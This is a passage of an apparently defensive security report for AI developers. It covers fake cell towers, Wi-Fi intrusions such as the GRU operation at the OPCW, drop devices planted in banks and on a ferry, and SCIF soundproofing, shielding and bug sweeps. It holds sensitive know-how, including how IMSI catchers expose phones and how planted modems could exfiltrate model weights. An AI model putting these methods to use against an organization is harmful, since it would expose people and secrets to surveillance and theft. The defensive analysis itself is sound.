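Few companies could keep phones locked away across a whole office, because staff use them to log in, travel and talk to their families. Phone lockers therefore suit the few rooms where people discuss unpublished research. They protect only what people say in those rooms. If somebody collects an infected phone after a meeting and messages a colleague a summary, the spy can read it.

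## Field measurements of fake cell towers and Wi-Fi intrusion from outside a building

A spy who can't get spyware onto a phone can still learn from the radio signals between the phone and the network. Phones regularly identify themselves to nearby cell towers, and a spy in a parked car can imitate a tower. An office Wi-Fi network that reaches the street also gives an outsider a way into the company's computers.

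### How a fake tower works

Every SIM card holds a permanent number, the IMSI (international mobile subscriber identity), which identifies the customer to the network. Anyone who could pick up this number by radio could track its owner, so the network gives each phone a temporary number and replaces it every few hours. A tower that doesn't recognize a temporary number can request the permanent one. It does this before the phone and the network have proved their identities to each other, because the network needs the permanent number to look up the secret it shares with the phone.

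An IMSI catcher exploits this with a portable transmitter that imitates a tower. Phones generally prefer a strong signal, so nearby phones connect to it, and it requests each one's permanent number. It can then release them back to the real network. *Detecting IMSI-Catchers by Characterizing Identity Exposing Messages in Cellular Traffic* (Tucker, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a homemade device at as little as $1,000. Police versions cost far more. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, estimates in *Rayhunter What We Have Found So Far* (2025) that using one takes trained staff and nearly $1 million of equipment.

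What else the spy gets depends on the generation of the network. A 2G phone proves its identity to the network but doesn't check the network's identity, so a fake tower can tell the phone not to encrypt, and record its calls and texts. Phones have checked the network since 3G, but *SeaGlass* (Ney, Smith and colleagues, 2017) notes that some IMSI catchers force newer phones down to 2G. In 4G, the permanent number still travels unencrypted before the check.

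5G can close this gap. The phone encrypts its permanent number before sending it, producing a concealed identifier that looks different each time. But many 5G networks still use 4G for their control messages, which leaves them with the same weakness. On full, or standalone, 5G networks, the operator also has to switch the encryption on. According to *5G-Shark* (2026), recent measurements suggest that most have not, so the number still travels in readable form. 5G also does less to protect the number that identifies the handset.

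A spy who captures a phone's concealed identifier does not learn the owner's name, but can use it to check whether someone who came on Monday is back on Thursday. *Privacy-preserving authentication for military 5G networks* (2025) explains how. The spy replays the identifier to the network when a phone connects later. The network responds with a challenge meant for the original subscriber, and the phone's reaction reveals whether it belongs to the same person. In *5Gone* (2026), researchers captured concealed identifiers from every phone model they tried on an operator's live 5G network. A Xiaomi phone would not connect to that network, so they tested it only in the laboratory.

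| What the spy wants | 2G | 4G, and 5G that relies on 4G | Standalone 5G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is nearby | Exposed | Exposed | Hidden if the operator encrypts the number, though a spy can still check for a known phone |
| Ordinary calls and texts | Exposed | Protected, unless the phone drops to 2G | Protected, unless the phone drops to 2G |
| Messages and calls in end-to-end encrypted apps | Protected | Protected | Protected |

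End-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal encrypt data on one user's phone and decrypt it on the other's, so the operator of a fake tower that relays the data can see only when the phone communicates and how much it sends. This encryption also protects against a spy inside the phone company. *SilentAir Hackers Intercept Calls, SMS From Inside Mobile Networks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes attackers who took over parts of mobile networks and intercepted calls and texts, mainly those of subscribers in Taiwan, without needing to be near their targets.

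### Searching Washington and Seattle

In November 2017, US Senator Ron Wyden asked the Department of Homeland Security whether it had seen foreign IMSI catchers in Washington. According to its *Response to Senator Ron Wyden's November 17 2017 Letter* (2018), the department had observed activity in and outside the capital that appeared consistent with IMSI catchers, but had not confirmed the cause. It also had no equipment of its own to detect them.

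The Department of Homeland Security (2018) added in May that the observations came from a pilot project between January and November 2017, and that some were near the White House. Other agencies had investigated and traced some of the signals to legitimate towers. An unnamed official told reporters that the detections came from a 90-day trial with a contractor's equipment, according to Talking Points Memo. The department's letters to Wyden don't give the number of sensors, detections or false alarms. The pilot can't show whether any foreign service used an IMSI catcher in Washington, though foreign services have strong reasons to operate there.

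In spring 2016, Ney and colleagues searched for fake cell towers by putting $502 sensors in the trunks of 15 ride-share cars, nine in Seattle and six in Milwaukee. They collected about two million scans of 2G signals over roughly two months and looked for towers that seemed to be in two places at once, as a real tower would if a moving device copied its identity.

In Seattle this test flagged 13 of 1,137 towers. Six were clearly false alarms. The other seven looked more like a moving transmitter, but no other test supported that explanation, and the team thought signals traveling across water or a phone company's temporary tower were more likely causes. To see what the test would miss, they added one fake reading to the data for each of 100 real towers. The test caught 53 of the fake readings.

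In a separate check, the University of Washington's *Catching the IMSI Catchers* (2017) found that one of about 2,000 transmissions from a tower near Seattle's airport had properties that would have been unexpected anywhere in the city. The university called the transmission consistent with an IMSI catcher, but nobody has confirmed that one sent it.

The cars would have missed many short operations. In the team's simulation, at least one car in Seattle came within range of a device only 24 percent of the time if the device ran for an hour, and over 68 percent of the time if it ran for more than 12 hours. An AI developer has an easier task than a city, because it can leave a sensor running at the one address it cares about.

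### Protests and a courthouse

Rayhunter, EFF's free detection software, runs on a cheap mobile hotspot and monitors how cell towers interact with it. EFF estimates that people have installed it on thousands of devices. Volunteers took it to dozens of American protests and found no evidence of IMSI catchers. EFF is fairly confident that Rayhunter detected IMSI catchers in Chicago and New York, where the hotspot repeatedly sent its permanent number for a couple of hours before the alerts stopped. EFF also reported a likely detection at a cruise port in the Turks and Caicos Islands.

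When EFF tested Rayhunter against a commercial IMSI catcher, a test few other projects have been able to run, it caught every attack. However, the test covered only one product. *Devilray* (2026), a paper about what IMSI-catcher detectors miss, cites a 2025 news report of phone surveillance at a protest against US immigration enforcement. Rayhunter also produces false alarms in some countries outside the US that still run ordinary 2G networks.

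The best published evidence of an IMSI catcher in use comes from Tucker and colleagues. They looked for what an IMSI catcher must do to succeed, whereas earlier detectors looked for odd towers. They identified 53 kinds of message that make a phone reveal its permanent number, either by asking for it or by telling the phone to discard its temporary one, and measured the share of connections that contained such a message.

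In more than 400 hours of recordings in the United States and Europe, the typical share on 4G networks was below 3 percent. It stayed low at a football game with over 90,000 spectators and beside runways, where planeloads of phones reconnect at once. With homemade IMSI catchers in a sealed laboratory enclosure, the share reached 100 percent.

The researchers then spent two hours in a coffee shop opposite a courthouse where a prominent public figure was due to appear. The median share was 29 percent, with peaks of about 40 percent around the time the person arrived. When they returned on an ordinary day, the median was 1.3 percent. The difference is far too large to be chance, and the messages were not the kind that an overloaded tower sends. But a statistical test can't identify the cause, and the law-enforcement agency they notified thanked them without confirming anything.

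Experts quoted in the Daily Herald's *Officials* in 2018 thought IMSI catchers had recognizable signals. The suspicious tower at the courthouse broadcast the same identifying codes as a legitimate tower, and Tucker and colleagues concluded that older methods would have missed it.

### Why an alarm rarely settles anything

Legitimate towers also behave oddly, because phone companies bring in temporary ones for big events, misconfigure permanent ones and reorganize their networks. If none of this explains an alarm, the fake tower may still belong to the police. Milwaukee's police used IMSI catchers about ten times a month between 2011 and 2015, according to records that Ney and colleagues cite, and the police in Fontana, California, reportedly used them more than 300 times in two years. *US police SUVs can sweep up every nearby phone signal* (Radauskas, 2026) describes American patrol vehicles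 that carry such equipment. Criminals also use fake towers, to send scam texts. EFF (2026) complains that police departments resist releasing their logs, so a company that detects a fake tower outside its office usually can't find out whose it is.

Detecting no suspicious transmissions doesn't prove that a building is safe either, because a spy can listen without transmitting. A network contacts a phone by broadcasting a short message, normally addressed to the phone's temporary number. *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* (2020) reports that 6.6 percent of 588,921 such messages contained a permanent number instead, exposing 11,873 different subscribers. But a passive listener has to wait for the network to broadcast a permanent number, whereas a fake tower can request one from every phone in range.

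### The car beside the OPCW

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. Their target was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which was investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. According to DutchNews.nl (2018), they parked a rented Citroën at the hotel next door.

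The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament that the equipment in the car's trunk could intercept and manipulate Wi-Fi traffic. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018), which reprints the ministry's statement, adds that the antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf. The equipment was running on April 13 when Dutch intelligence officers, with British support, stepped in and escorted the team out of the country. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the OPCW's security had not been breached.

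According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, data on the seized equipment showed that it had connected to a Lausanne hotel's Wi-Fi in September 2016, on the dates when GRU officers allegedly broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there. Other officers then allegedly used the official's credentials to get into the anti-doping organization's network in Canada. The indictment describes such trips as a fallback for when remote hacking had failed to capture a password, or the captured password didn't give enough access. No court has tested these charges, but seized equipment that recorded where it had been is much stronger evidence than an odd radio signal.

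The Lausanne operation is more worrying for an AI developer, because researchers who travel to conferences use hotel Wi-Fi that their company doesn't run.

### Through the neighbor's Wi-Fi

Four years later, hackers attributed to the same service got into a Washington organization's Wi-Fi without sending anyone to the site. The security company Volexity discovered the intrusion shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and published its findings in 2024. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025) attributes the intrusion to the group known as APT28 or Fancy Bear and says the targets had expertise on Ukraine.

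SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes how the hackers got in. They guessed employees' passwords by trying common ones against many accounts, but they couldn't log in to the target's internet-facing service because it also required a second proof of identity. The target's Wi-Fi didn't require the second proof, so they broke into an organization across the street, found a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter, and used it to join the target's Wi-Fi. They had also broken into a third organization nearby, whose Wi-Fi range covered both of the others.

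Volexity's investigation took a month and a half, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*. The company could not name the attackers with confidence until Microsoft published a report on the group in April 2024.

This method doesn't require a car or people near the target, so the attackers can't be caught there, as the Dutch caught the team in The Hague. Guards and cameras can't see the attack either. It depends on weak Wi-Fi security, which a company can fix by admitting only devices that hold a certificate it has issued, and by giving Wi-Fi users no more access than they would have from the internet. The company can't fix its neighbors' computers, however. A drop device would give an attacker similar access, but someone would have to carry it into the building.

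### What a car outside an AI developer could learn

An IMSI catcher parked near a research office would mostly reveal who attends and when. The subscriber numbers it collects come without names, but a government can often get the names from a phone company, and a spy can identify someone by detecting the same number at the office every day and outside a house every night. The first three digits show the subscriber's home country, so a group of foreign visitors would stand out. If the phones of one research team stay past midnight for a week, a large training run may have started or gone wrong. At a compute site, where few people work, the same method could pick out the technicians worth recruiting.

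On a busy city street, the device would also pick up the phones of passersby and of staff at neighboring companies, so a list from one afternoon would be of little use. A rented office is better than a car because a spy could compare lists over months without a vehicle that guards might notice. A spy may not need a fake tower, though. EFF lists license-plate readers and commercial location data among the easier ways for police to find out who was at a place, and a camera in a window opposite would record faces.

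Conversations are much harder to get from outside. A fake tower can capture only calls and texts made while the phone is connected to it, and usually only over 2G. Lockdown Mode on iPhones and a setting on many Android phones switch 2G off. Wi-Fi is more dangerous than the cellular signal, because a successful intrusion can lead to documents, code and passwords.

Phone lockers hide attendance only if they block radio signals, because a phone in an ordinary locker keeps communicating with the network. Airplane mode stops that, but only if people switch it on before they get near the building. Few companies could ask their staff to do this every day, but a company could ask it for a confidential visit or an unannounced meeting with a partner.

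## Incident reports of network devices planted inside buildings

The Russian hackers who entered a Washington organization's network through its neighbor's Wi-Fi needed a computer within radio range of the target. Someone who can get inside the building for a few minutes can leave a computer there instead. Criminals have robbed banks this way, and French prosecutors suspect a sailor of helping a foreign power try something similar on a passenger ferry.

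### What a drop device does

A company's strongest network defenses, such as its firewall, usually guard its connection to the internet, while computers inside the building often trust one another more. A drop device is planted inside those defenses. It can join the network as another computer, or sit on the cable between a machine and its network socket and copy the traffic that passes. If it communicates with its owner through its own mobile modem, that connection bypasses the company's internet line, so the firewall can't block it.

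For the same reason, a drop device can open an outside connection to a network that the company keeps off the internet. Attackers have also reached isolated networks with USB devices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a count by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software that did this over 15 years.

Keyloggers and doctored cables attach to a single computer. The Soviet implants in American typewriters were an early form of keylogger.

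| Device | Where it attaches | What its owner gets | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keylogger | Between one keyboard and its computer | Everything typed there, including passwords | Logins that also require a security key or fingerprint |
| Doctored USB cable, from $180 | One computer's USB port | Control of that computer | Company-issued cables, blocked USB ports |
| Drop device | A network socket, switch or cable | A base for exploring the whole network | Sockets that admit only approved machines |

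An attacker can sometimes get a doctored cable or drive into a building without going inside, by leaving it, perhaps marked with the company's logo, where employees will pick it up.

### The false cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui

The best-known story about planted keyloggers is probably wrong. In 2005 Accountancy Age's *Bank attack used key-loggers costing just £20* reported, citing unnamed sources, that cleaners or people posing as cleaners had attached battery-sized keyloggers to computers at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. RAND's reports also describe the attackers as posing as janitors. But iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui* reported that officials denied the story. The detective who led the investigation later gave a different account.

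According to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*, a security guard let two hackers into the bank, probably in September 2004. They installed a keylogging program but no hardware. The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009) describes the program as a commercial product of the kind parents use to watch their children. Antivirus software ignored it because it was legitimate, and it saved its recordings on the same computer, so it created no network traffic for the bank to notice.

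Three or four weeks later the guard let the hackers in again. They collected the passwords of an ordinary user and of a supervisor who could approve payments, and tried to send £229 million to 20 accounts in 10 countries. An error in their instructions made the system prompt for a confirmation that nobody gave, so the bank lost nothing. Staff then found cut cables and broken computers. The guard had made the bank's motion-triggered cameras less sensitive but had missed two or three, which recorded the three men coming in.

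Neither stricter checks on cleaners nor a rule that guards accompany visitors would have prevented this. The bank later required a one-time password and a fingerprint check for every login, so a recorded password alone is not enough to log in.

### Bank thefts in Eastern Europe and Indonesia

In 2017 and 2018 the Russian security company Kaspersky investigated a series of thefts in which intruders had planted hardware. Kaspersky's *DarkVishnya* reports that intruders posing as couriers or job seekers entered offices of at least eight Eastern European banks and connected a device to the network, in some cases in a meeting room. They used cheap laptops, small Raspberry Pi computers or a USB attack tool about as big as a flash drive. Each device had a mobile connection, which the thieves used from outside to look for open folders, capture or guess passwords, and work their way to the computers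 that handled payments. Some of the offices were regional branches, at least one in another country, so the thieves avoided the guards at headquarters.

Kaspersky estimated the damage at tens of millions of dollars. Vijayan reports in *Criminals Use Locally Connected Devices to Attack, Loot Banks* that the thieves took some of the money through fraudulent cash-machine withdrawals. Kaspersky did not identify the thieves.

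Kaspersky's *DarkVishnya attacks from inside* explains that the source of the attacks was hard to find because security teams normally trace malicious activity to a machine on their equipment list, and every machine on the banks' lists was clean.

Group-IB (2025), another security company, described a Raspberry Pi with a 4G modem that someone had attached to the same network switch as a bank's cash machine. Its investigators noticed that a server monitoring the bank's network sent out a signal every ten minutes and kept trying to contact the Raspberry Pi. Ordinary forensic tools did not show the program responsible, because the intruders had hidden it in a way nobody had publicly documented. The investigators found it only by copying the server's memory.

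By then the intruders could reach almost every other server in the data center through the monitoring server. They had also taken over a mail server with its own internet connection, so they still had access after the bank removed the Raspberry Pi. Group-IB says they wanted to fake the approvals for cash withdrawals and that the investigation stopped them first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UNC2891 Money Mule Network Reveals Full Scope of ATM Fraud Operation* links the same group to three attacks on two Indonesian banks between 2022 and 2024, part of a wider operation in which hired people withdrew cash with cloned cards. Group-IB traced the earliest break-in to 2017. It has not said who attached the device.

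Both companies sell security services and write about their clients' cases, so their reports can't show how common such attacks are. According to ITWeb, Kaspersky's Sergey Golovanov called the attacks rare but noted similar ones in Latin America. His claim that they are rare is more believable because Kaspersky would profit from alarm. But a bank eventually investigates when money goes missing, while an AI developer whose training code is copied may never have a reason to look, because the original stays in place.

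### The Raspberry Pi at NASA

In 2018, a hacker breached the network of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) reports that the hacker got in by targeting a Raspberry Pi that was connected without authorization, and used the account of an outside partner. News reports often treat the breach as a drop-device case, but the Inspector General does not say that the hacker put the computer there, and Fortune (2019) notes that it is unclear who did. An employee may have connected it because it was useful.

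The hacker went unnoticed for about 10 months, reached two of the laboratory's three main networks and took about 500 megabytes from 23 files. That is tiny compared with a set of model weights, but it could hold about 250 code bases of 50,000 lines each. Johnson Space Center, which runs human spaceflight, disconnected from the shared gateway for about six months because it feared the hacker would move into its systems.

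JPL's rules required staff to register every device. The auditors sampled 13 systems and found that four were not properly recorded. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible kept their own spreadsheets and periodically updated the official database from them. One said that the database's update function sometimes failed and that he later forgot to enter the new equipment. A device that an employee forgot to register can therefore be almost as useful to an outsider as a planted one, without requiring a break-in.

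### The ferry Fantastic

The clearest recent case with a suspected state behind it occurred on the Fantastic, a ferry of the Italian operator Grandi Navi Veloci. Insurance Journal (2025), carrying a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, describes two small Raspberry computers on board, both with mobile modems. Investigators found the first in November 2025, attached to a computer in a restricted area, after it set off security alerts. They found the second on a different computer in December.

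The intruders tried to enter the ship's office network, which would have let them pose as a legitimate user. They did not reach the navigation or propulsion systems, because these ran on a separate network and nobody could control them remotely. French authorities held the ship overnight at the port of Sète for checks.

French authorities have charged a Latvian crew member with acting for an unnamed foreign power, according to Associated Press' *France probes 'foreign interference' after remote control malware found on passenger ferry* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *Second Seafarer Arrested in Ferry Malware Case* (2025) reports that Italian police arrested another Latvian. Investigators suspect the GRU because the tools and methods resemble those in earlier operations that US agencies have described. However, criminals can copy published methods, and the crew member's lawyer has called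 the Russian theory unnecessary, according to TrasportoEuropa. The type of device is also unclear, since Il Sole 24 Ore wrote of a USB key or a hard disk. If the Bloomberg account is right, removing the first device did little good, because whoever planted it could apparently still get aboard.

According to *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, a personal essay from 2026, hackers working for drug traffickers planted devices at the port of Antwerp between 2011 and 2013 to track containers with hidden drugs. The essay also covers two tankers that US officials boarded in August 2026 after intrusions into the ships' networks, but it mentions no planted device on either. No AI developer has publicly reported finding a drop device in an office or a data center.

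### How easily a stranger gets to a socket

Security companies sell tests in which their staff try to talk or sneak their way into a client's building. They tend to publish their best stories and leave out how many attempts failed, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often planting a device succeeds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the nearest published figure, from a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In 46 companies across eight countries, testers captured sensitive information just by looking around in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy screens, sponsored the experiment.

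The testers read screens and papers but didn't plant any devices. The result suggests that a stranger in an office often has 15 minutes undisturbed, which is long enough to plug in a device. It doesn't show whether the network would accept the device or how soon someone would find it.

### Sockets, lists and locks

The most direct defense is a network switch that carries no traffic until the connected machine proves its identity, usually with a certificate the company has installed. A job seeker who plugs a Raspberry Pi into a meeting-room socket then gets no network access. This defense has two common gaps. Printers, cameras and older machines often can't hold a certificate, so companies admit them by their hardware address, which another device can imitate. A device on the cable between an approved computer and the wall can wait for the computer to log in and then share its connection.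 Encrypting the link between each computer and the switch closes the second gap. Companies can also switch off unused sockets at almost no cost.

An inventory helps only if somebody regularly compares it with what is connected. Automatic alerts on new hardware do this continuously, and on the ferry they seem to have worked. They are less reliable when a device is disguised as ordinary hardware. Some of the bank thieves' devices appeared to the victims' computers as a keyboard or a flash drive.

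Escorts for couriers and job candidates would probably have stopped the Eastern European thieves, who relied on being left alone. Cleaners are harder to escort because they usually work after everyone else has gone home, so a company might have its most sensitive rooms cleaned during the day. Locks on network cabinets and racks keep out visitors, but not people with keys. A company needs a rule that two people must be present, and camera settings that a guard can't change alone, to protect itself against a guard like the one in London.

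The damage a device did depended largely on what it could reach. The ferry's operator had separated its networks and says the attempt had no consequences. JPL had not properly separated the systems its partners used, and the hacker moved from one mission's systems to another's.

### Management networks and maintenance staff

A compute site has few meeting rooms with spare sockets, and its most important connection is the management network. Most servers contain a small separate controller that lets an administrator restart the machine, reinstall its software or view its screen remotely. These controllers usually share their own network, and someone who planted a device on it could try to take over thousands of servers, bypassing the software that protects each one. A developer should therefore treat a spare port on that network as more sensitive than any office socket, and should not give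 any single monitoring server as much access as the one at the Indonesian bank had.

The people who could plant such a device are mostly maintenance and building staff rather than researchers. Technicians replace failed drives and cables every day, contractors service the cooling, and in a rented facility the landlord's staff may have keys. Plugging in small boxes is part of a technician's job, so a colleague who sees it has little reason to ask questions. The developer can require a work order for every change, photograph the rack before and after, and check both against the switch's record of newly connected hardware. Few people enter the hall, so if the records don't match, the developer has only a few people to question.

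A planted device can also have the bandwidth that stray emissions lack. A mobile connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would send a trillion one-byte weights in about 22 hours. A device with a large drive would not have to transmit at all if its owner could come back for it. Limiting how fast data leaves through the site's internet connection would not stop either method, so the developer has to set the limit at the servers that store the weights, where it prevents any machine inside the site from copying them quickly.

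The device still needs permission to read the weights, so its owner would first have to steal a login or break into an approved server, as the bank thieves did. That takes time and creates unusual traffic on a network where normal traffic is fairly predictable. The modem is also easier to detect at a compute site than in an office full of phones. If staff leave their phones outside the hall, any mobile signal from a rack is suspicious, and the metal around the modem may leave it with no usable signal.

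## Standards and tests for soundproofed rooms, shielded enclosures and bug sweeps

Governments have long built rooms to resist the methods described so far. In the US, these are SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), rooms or buildings accredited for the most closely held intelligence. The soundproofing in the official rules is meant to stop people overhearing by accident, and the rules call for radio shielding only where a specialist decides that the site needs it. These requirements are more modest than the claim in *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026) that a properly built SCIF is "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques".

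*Intelligence Community Directive 705* (2010), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets uniform requirements for all SCIFs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) contains the practical detail.

### A closed shell

In many offices the partition walls stop at the suspended ceiling, and voices pass over them through the space above. A SCIF wall runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, with sealant along both edges. The standard wall has three layers of 16-millimeter plasterboard, with sound-absorbing material between the studs. Floors and ceilings must resist sound and break-ins to the same degree as the walls. If staff leave secret papers out overnight and the building has no other layers of security, builders add steel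 mesh or plywood to slow an intruder.

Every duct, pipe and cable that crosses this shell is a possible leak, so designers limit their number. Sockets and cables go on the surface of a soundproofed wall, because a recessed box would leave a thin spot. Ducts need acoustic treatment, and those with openings larger than 96 square inches (about 0.06 square meters) also need steel bars or a grille to keep people out, with a hatch so that staff can inspect the bars. Designers avoid windows where they can. Any windows they include can't open, and must prevent people outside from seeing in or overhearing conversations.

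Some less obvious rules deal with wires. Installers remove or ground spare copper wires, since a spy could use them to carry sound out of the room. They must also assume that any telephone model without government approval sends room sound down its cable while hung up. A loudspeaker can work as a microphone, so fire-alarm speakers need an amplifier that passes the signal only into the room.

Entry requires two of three proofs of identity: a badge, a PIN or a body measurement such as a fingerprint. Guards must arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or within five if papers are left out and nothing else protects the area. Personal electronics stay outside by default. An official can admit simple devices such as calculators, but smartphones count as high risk, and few measures could make them acceptable.

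The US rules for construction abroad are much stricter than those at home, partly because of cases like the bugged US embassy in Moscow. In countries with a high technical threat, only Americans with top-secret clearances may close up the walls and paint them. In the United States, the rules recommend hiring American citizens and require extra precautions for foreign workers.

### What a listener outside hears

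Builders rate a wall by its sound transmission class (STC), a single number that is roughly the reduction in decibels at the frequencies of speech. SCIF walls must reach Sound Group 3, which is STC 45 or better. A listener outside such a wall may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it, and can't make out normal speech. Rooms with amplified sound, such as video-conference rooms, need Sound Group 4, which is STC 50 or better. Even a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible outside these rooms.

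Normal speech at 60 dB behind a wall rated 50 arrives at about 10 dB, and the background noise of a quiet office, about 35 dB, drowns it out. But this assumes that the wall has no holes. If a 10-square-meter wall contains a door one meter wide with a 5-millimeter gap underneath, the gap has an area of only 0.005 square meters. Nearly all the sound that reaches the gap goes through, while the wall lets through one part in 100,000. The gap therefore passes 50 times as much sound as the rest of the wall, and the effective rating falls from 50 to 33.

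| Wall rating | Normal speech (60 dB) outside | Loud speech (75 dB) outside | Normal speech with the door gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STC 35, an ordinary office partition | 25 dB | 40 dB | 29 dB |
| STC 45, Sound Group 3 | 15 dB | 30 dB | 27 dB |
| STC 50, Sound Group 4 | 10 dB | 25 dB | 27 dB |

With the gap, the best wall performs hardly better than the ordinary one, so thicker walls are a waste of money until someone seals the door. Ducts can be worse. If sound passed freely through a 96-square-inch opening, the wall rated 50 would perform like one rated 22, and speech would arrive at 38 dB, loud enough to follow in a quiet corridor.

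A wall panel's laboratory rating therefore reveals little about a finished room, and the industry tests each separately. A US military door specification published by WBDG, a building-design website, lists one standard for measuring sound loss in a laboratory and another for measuring it between rooms in a building. In a finished SCIF, testers close the doors, put a loudspeaker six feet (1.8 meters) from the wall and measure at many points outside, including doors and vents. They may accept a measured rating five points lower than the laboratory one, so a finished room needs 40 for Sound Group 3 and 45 for Sound Group 4.

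These tests measure how much sound gets out, which only partly determines whether someone outside can understand the speech. Some testers use measures of intelligibility that engineers developed for listeners inside auditoriums. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, warns that these measures give uncertain results for judging how well a room keeps speech in.

The ratings also assume an unaided ear. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that its acoustic rules are not intended to stop deliberate technical interception. A spy in the next office can press a sensor against the wall, filter out the hum of the building and record for months. A microphone planted in the wall cavity bypasses part of the wall's soundproofing. Building to Sound Group 4 protects an AI developer well against curious neighbors and visitors in the corridor, but stopping a professional eavesdropper also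 requires control of the adjoining rooms.

### Masking noise

If a room's walls don't block enough sound, a company can mask speech with noise. Installers put small speakers, or devices that vibrate the surface, on the doors, windows, ducts and shared walls that speech passes through. They then listen from outside and raise the volume until they can't understand what people in the room are saying.

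Masking works by lowering the signal-to-noise ratio. In the example with the door gap, speech reaches the corridor at 27 dB. If a masking speaker at the door produces 45 dB there, the speech is 18 dB below the noise, and people generally can't follow speech that is more than 5 to 10 dB below a steady noise. Adding a speaker is much cheaper than rebuilding the wall.

US rules allow a cassette, compact disc or digital player as the source of masking noise, but a spy who records the conversation and owns the same track can line the two up and subtract much of the noise. Random noise, ideally white noise, avoids this problem because there is no copy to buy. Even so, a spy with several microphones can suppress some of the noise from a fixed speaker.

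Masking also does not protect against a bug inside the room, because the speakers face away from the people talking. A bug can be hidden in the masking equipment itself, so the equipment must not contain a radio receiver, any recording function must be off, and sweep teams inspect it.

### Distance, shielding and power

Protection against compromising emanations starts with the area around the machine where a spy couldn't practically collect signals, or where the organization has the authority to find and remove the spy's equipment. US planners call this area the inspectable space. NATO similarly sorts equipment into three levels, depending on whether a spy could get within roughly 1, 20 or 100 meters. In open space, a signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 meters than at 1 meter, and 40 dB weaker at 100 meters, so a machine with 100 meters of guarded ground around it can emit 10,000 times as much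 power as one with 1 meter, for the same risk.

An organization without enough land has to weaken the signal itself. The organization can buy specially treated equipment or put commercial equipment in a shielded enclosure, according to Adamo Security, a company that builds SCIFs. An ordinary SCIF usually uses a lighter measure, a layer of metal foil in the walls. A government TEMPEST specialist may require the foil if the site's own walls and distance don't provide enough protection.

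A full shielded enclosure is a metal box around a room or a rack of machines. Kuhn's 100 dB figure for a spy with an antenna right beside the shield comes from NSA specification 94-106. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft for AI companies, proposes such enclosures for the racks that process model weights.

The hard part of shielding a room is letting in air, people and electricity. A metal tube much narrower than half a radio wavelength weakens the wave by roughly 30 dB for each tube-width of length. Cooling air can flow through a steel honeycomb whose cells are four times as deep as they are wide, while signals lose around 100 dB. A slit leaks more than a hole of the same area because the slit's length determines which signals escape. At 1 gigahertz, half a wavelength is 15 centimeters, so a slit that long along a door frame can leak strongly even if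 it is too thin to see. Shielded doors have springy metal strips around the edge to close such slits, but the strips get dirty and bend with use.

Unfiltered power cables would carry signals out through the wall, as Bell's engineers found with their cipher machine. A filter where the cable enters lets through the mains current, which alternates 60 times a second, and blocks the much faster signals from the electronics. Data can enter on optical fiber, which carries light and doesn't conduct stray currents.

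To test a shielded enclosure, engineers place a transmitter and a receiver a fixed distance apart, measure the signal, and repeat the measurement with the shield between them. The difference between the two measurements is the attenuation. They do this at many frequencies, since a door that blocks one may leak another. They must test again after repairs or when new cables are installed.

How much shielding a site needs is in dispute. In July 2023 the US Navy required approved shielding material in every new or renovated SCIF, according to Adamo Security. In NISPPAC (2024), minutes of a committee where officials and defense contractors discuss security rules, a contractors' representative complained that the government had no common policy for applying TEMPEST rules. According to NISPPAC (2026), officials were drafting a risk-assessment tool by March 2026, and industry members objected that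 it was rating nearly every case "high risk". Contractors pay for the shielding, so they have a financial reason to object, but if the tool does rate nearly every case the same, it can't help anyone decide which rooms to shield first.

### Cables between protected areas

When a cable carries unencrypted secrets between two secure rooms (SCIFs), US rules require a protected distribution system, defined in the national standard CNSSI 7003. In practice this means hardened conduit, sometimes with a tamper alarm, so that an intruder can't reach the cable unnoticed.

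Encryption protects the data on a cable even without a conduit. A company may still want both, because an intruder who reaches an encrypted cable can cut it, measure how much traffic it carries, or attach a device to exploit any later mistake in the encryption.

### What a bug sweep does

None of this construction removes a device that somebody carries in later. A bug sweep, formally called technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM), combines several kinds of search because each kind misses some devices.

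| Method | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Radio search | Devices that transmit during the search | Recorders that store audio; devices that are switched off or waiting |
| Nonlinear junction detector | Electronic parts, with or without power | Devices inside or next to legitimate electronics |
| X-ray | Parts that someone has added to furniture or equipment | Objects nobody puts through the machine; additions that look like original parts |
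| Thermal camera | Warm spots from powered devices behind a surface | Devices without power, or beside equipment that is already warm |
| Physical inspection | Extra boxes and cables, fresh plaster, broken seals | Devices sealed inside walls or ordinary products |

A radio search can miss a recorder behind a television, like the one at OpenAI, and so can a junction detector, because the television is full of electronics. No search of a room will reveal spyware on a phone that its owner has taken home, or a laser aimed at the room from across the street.

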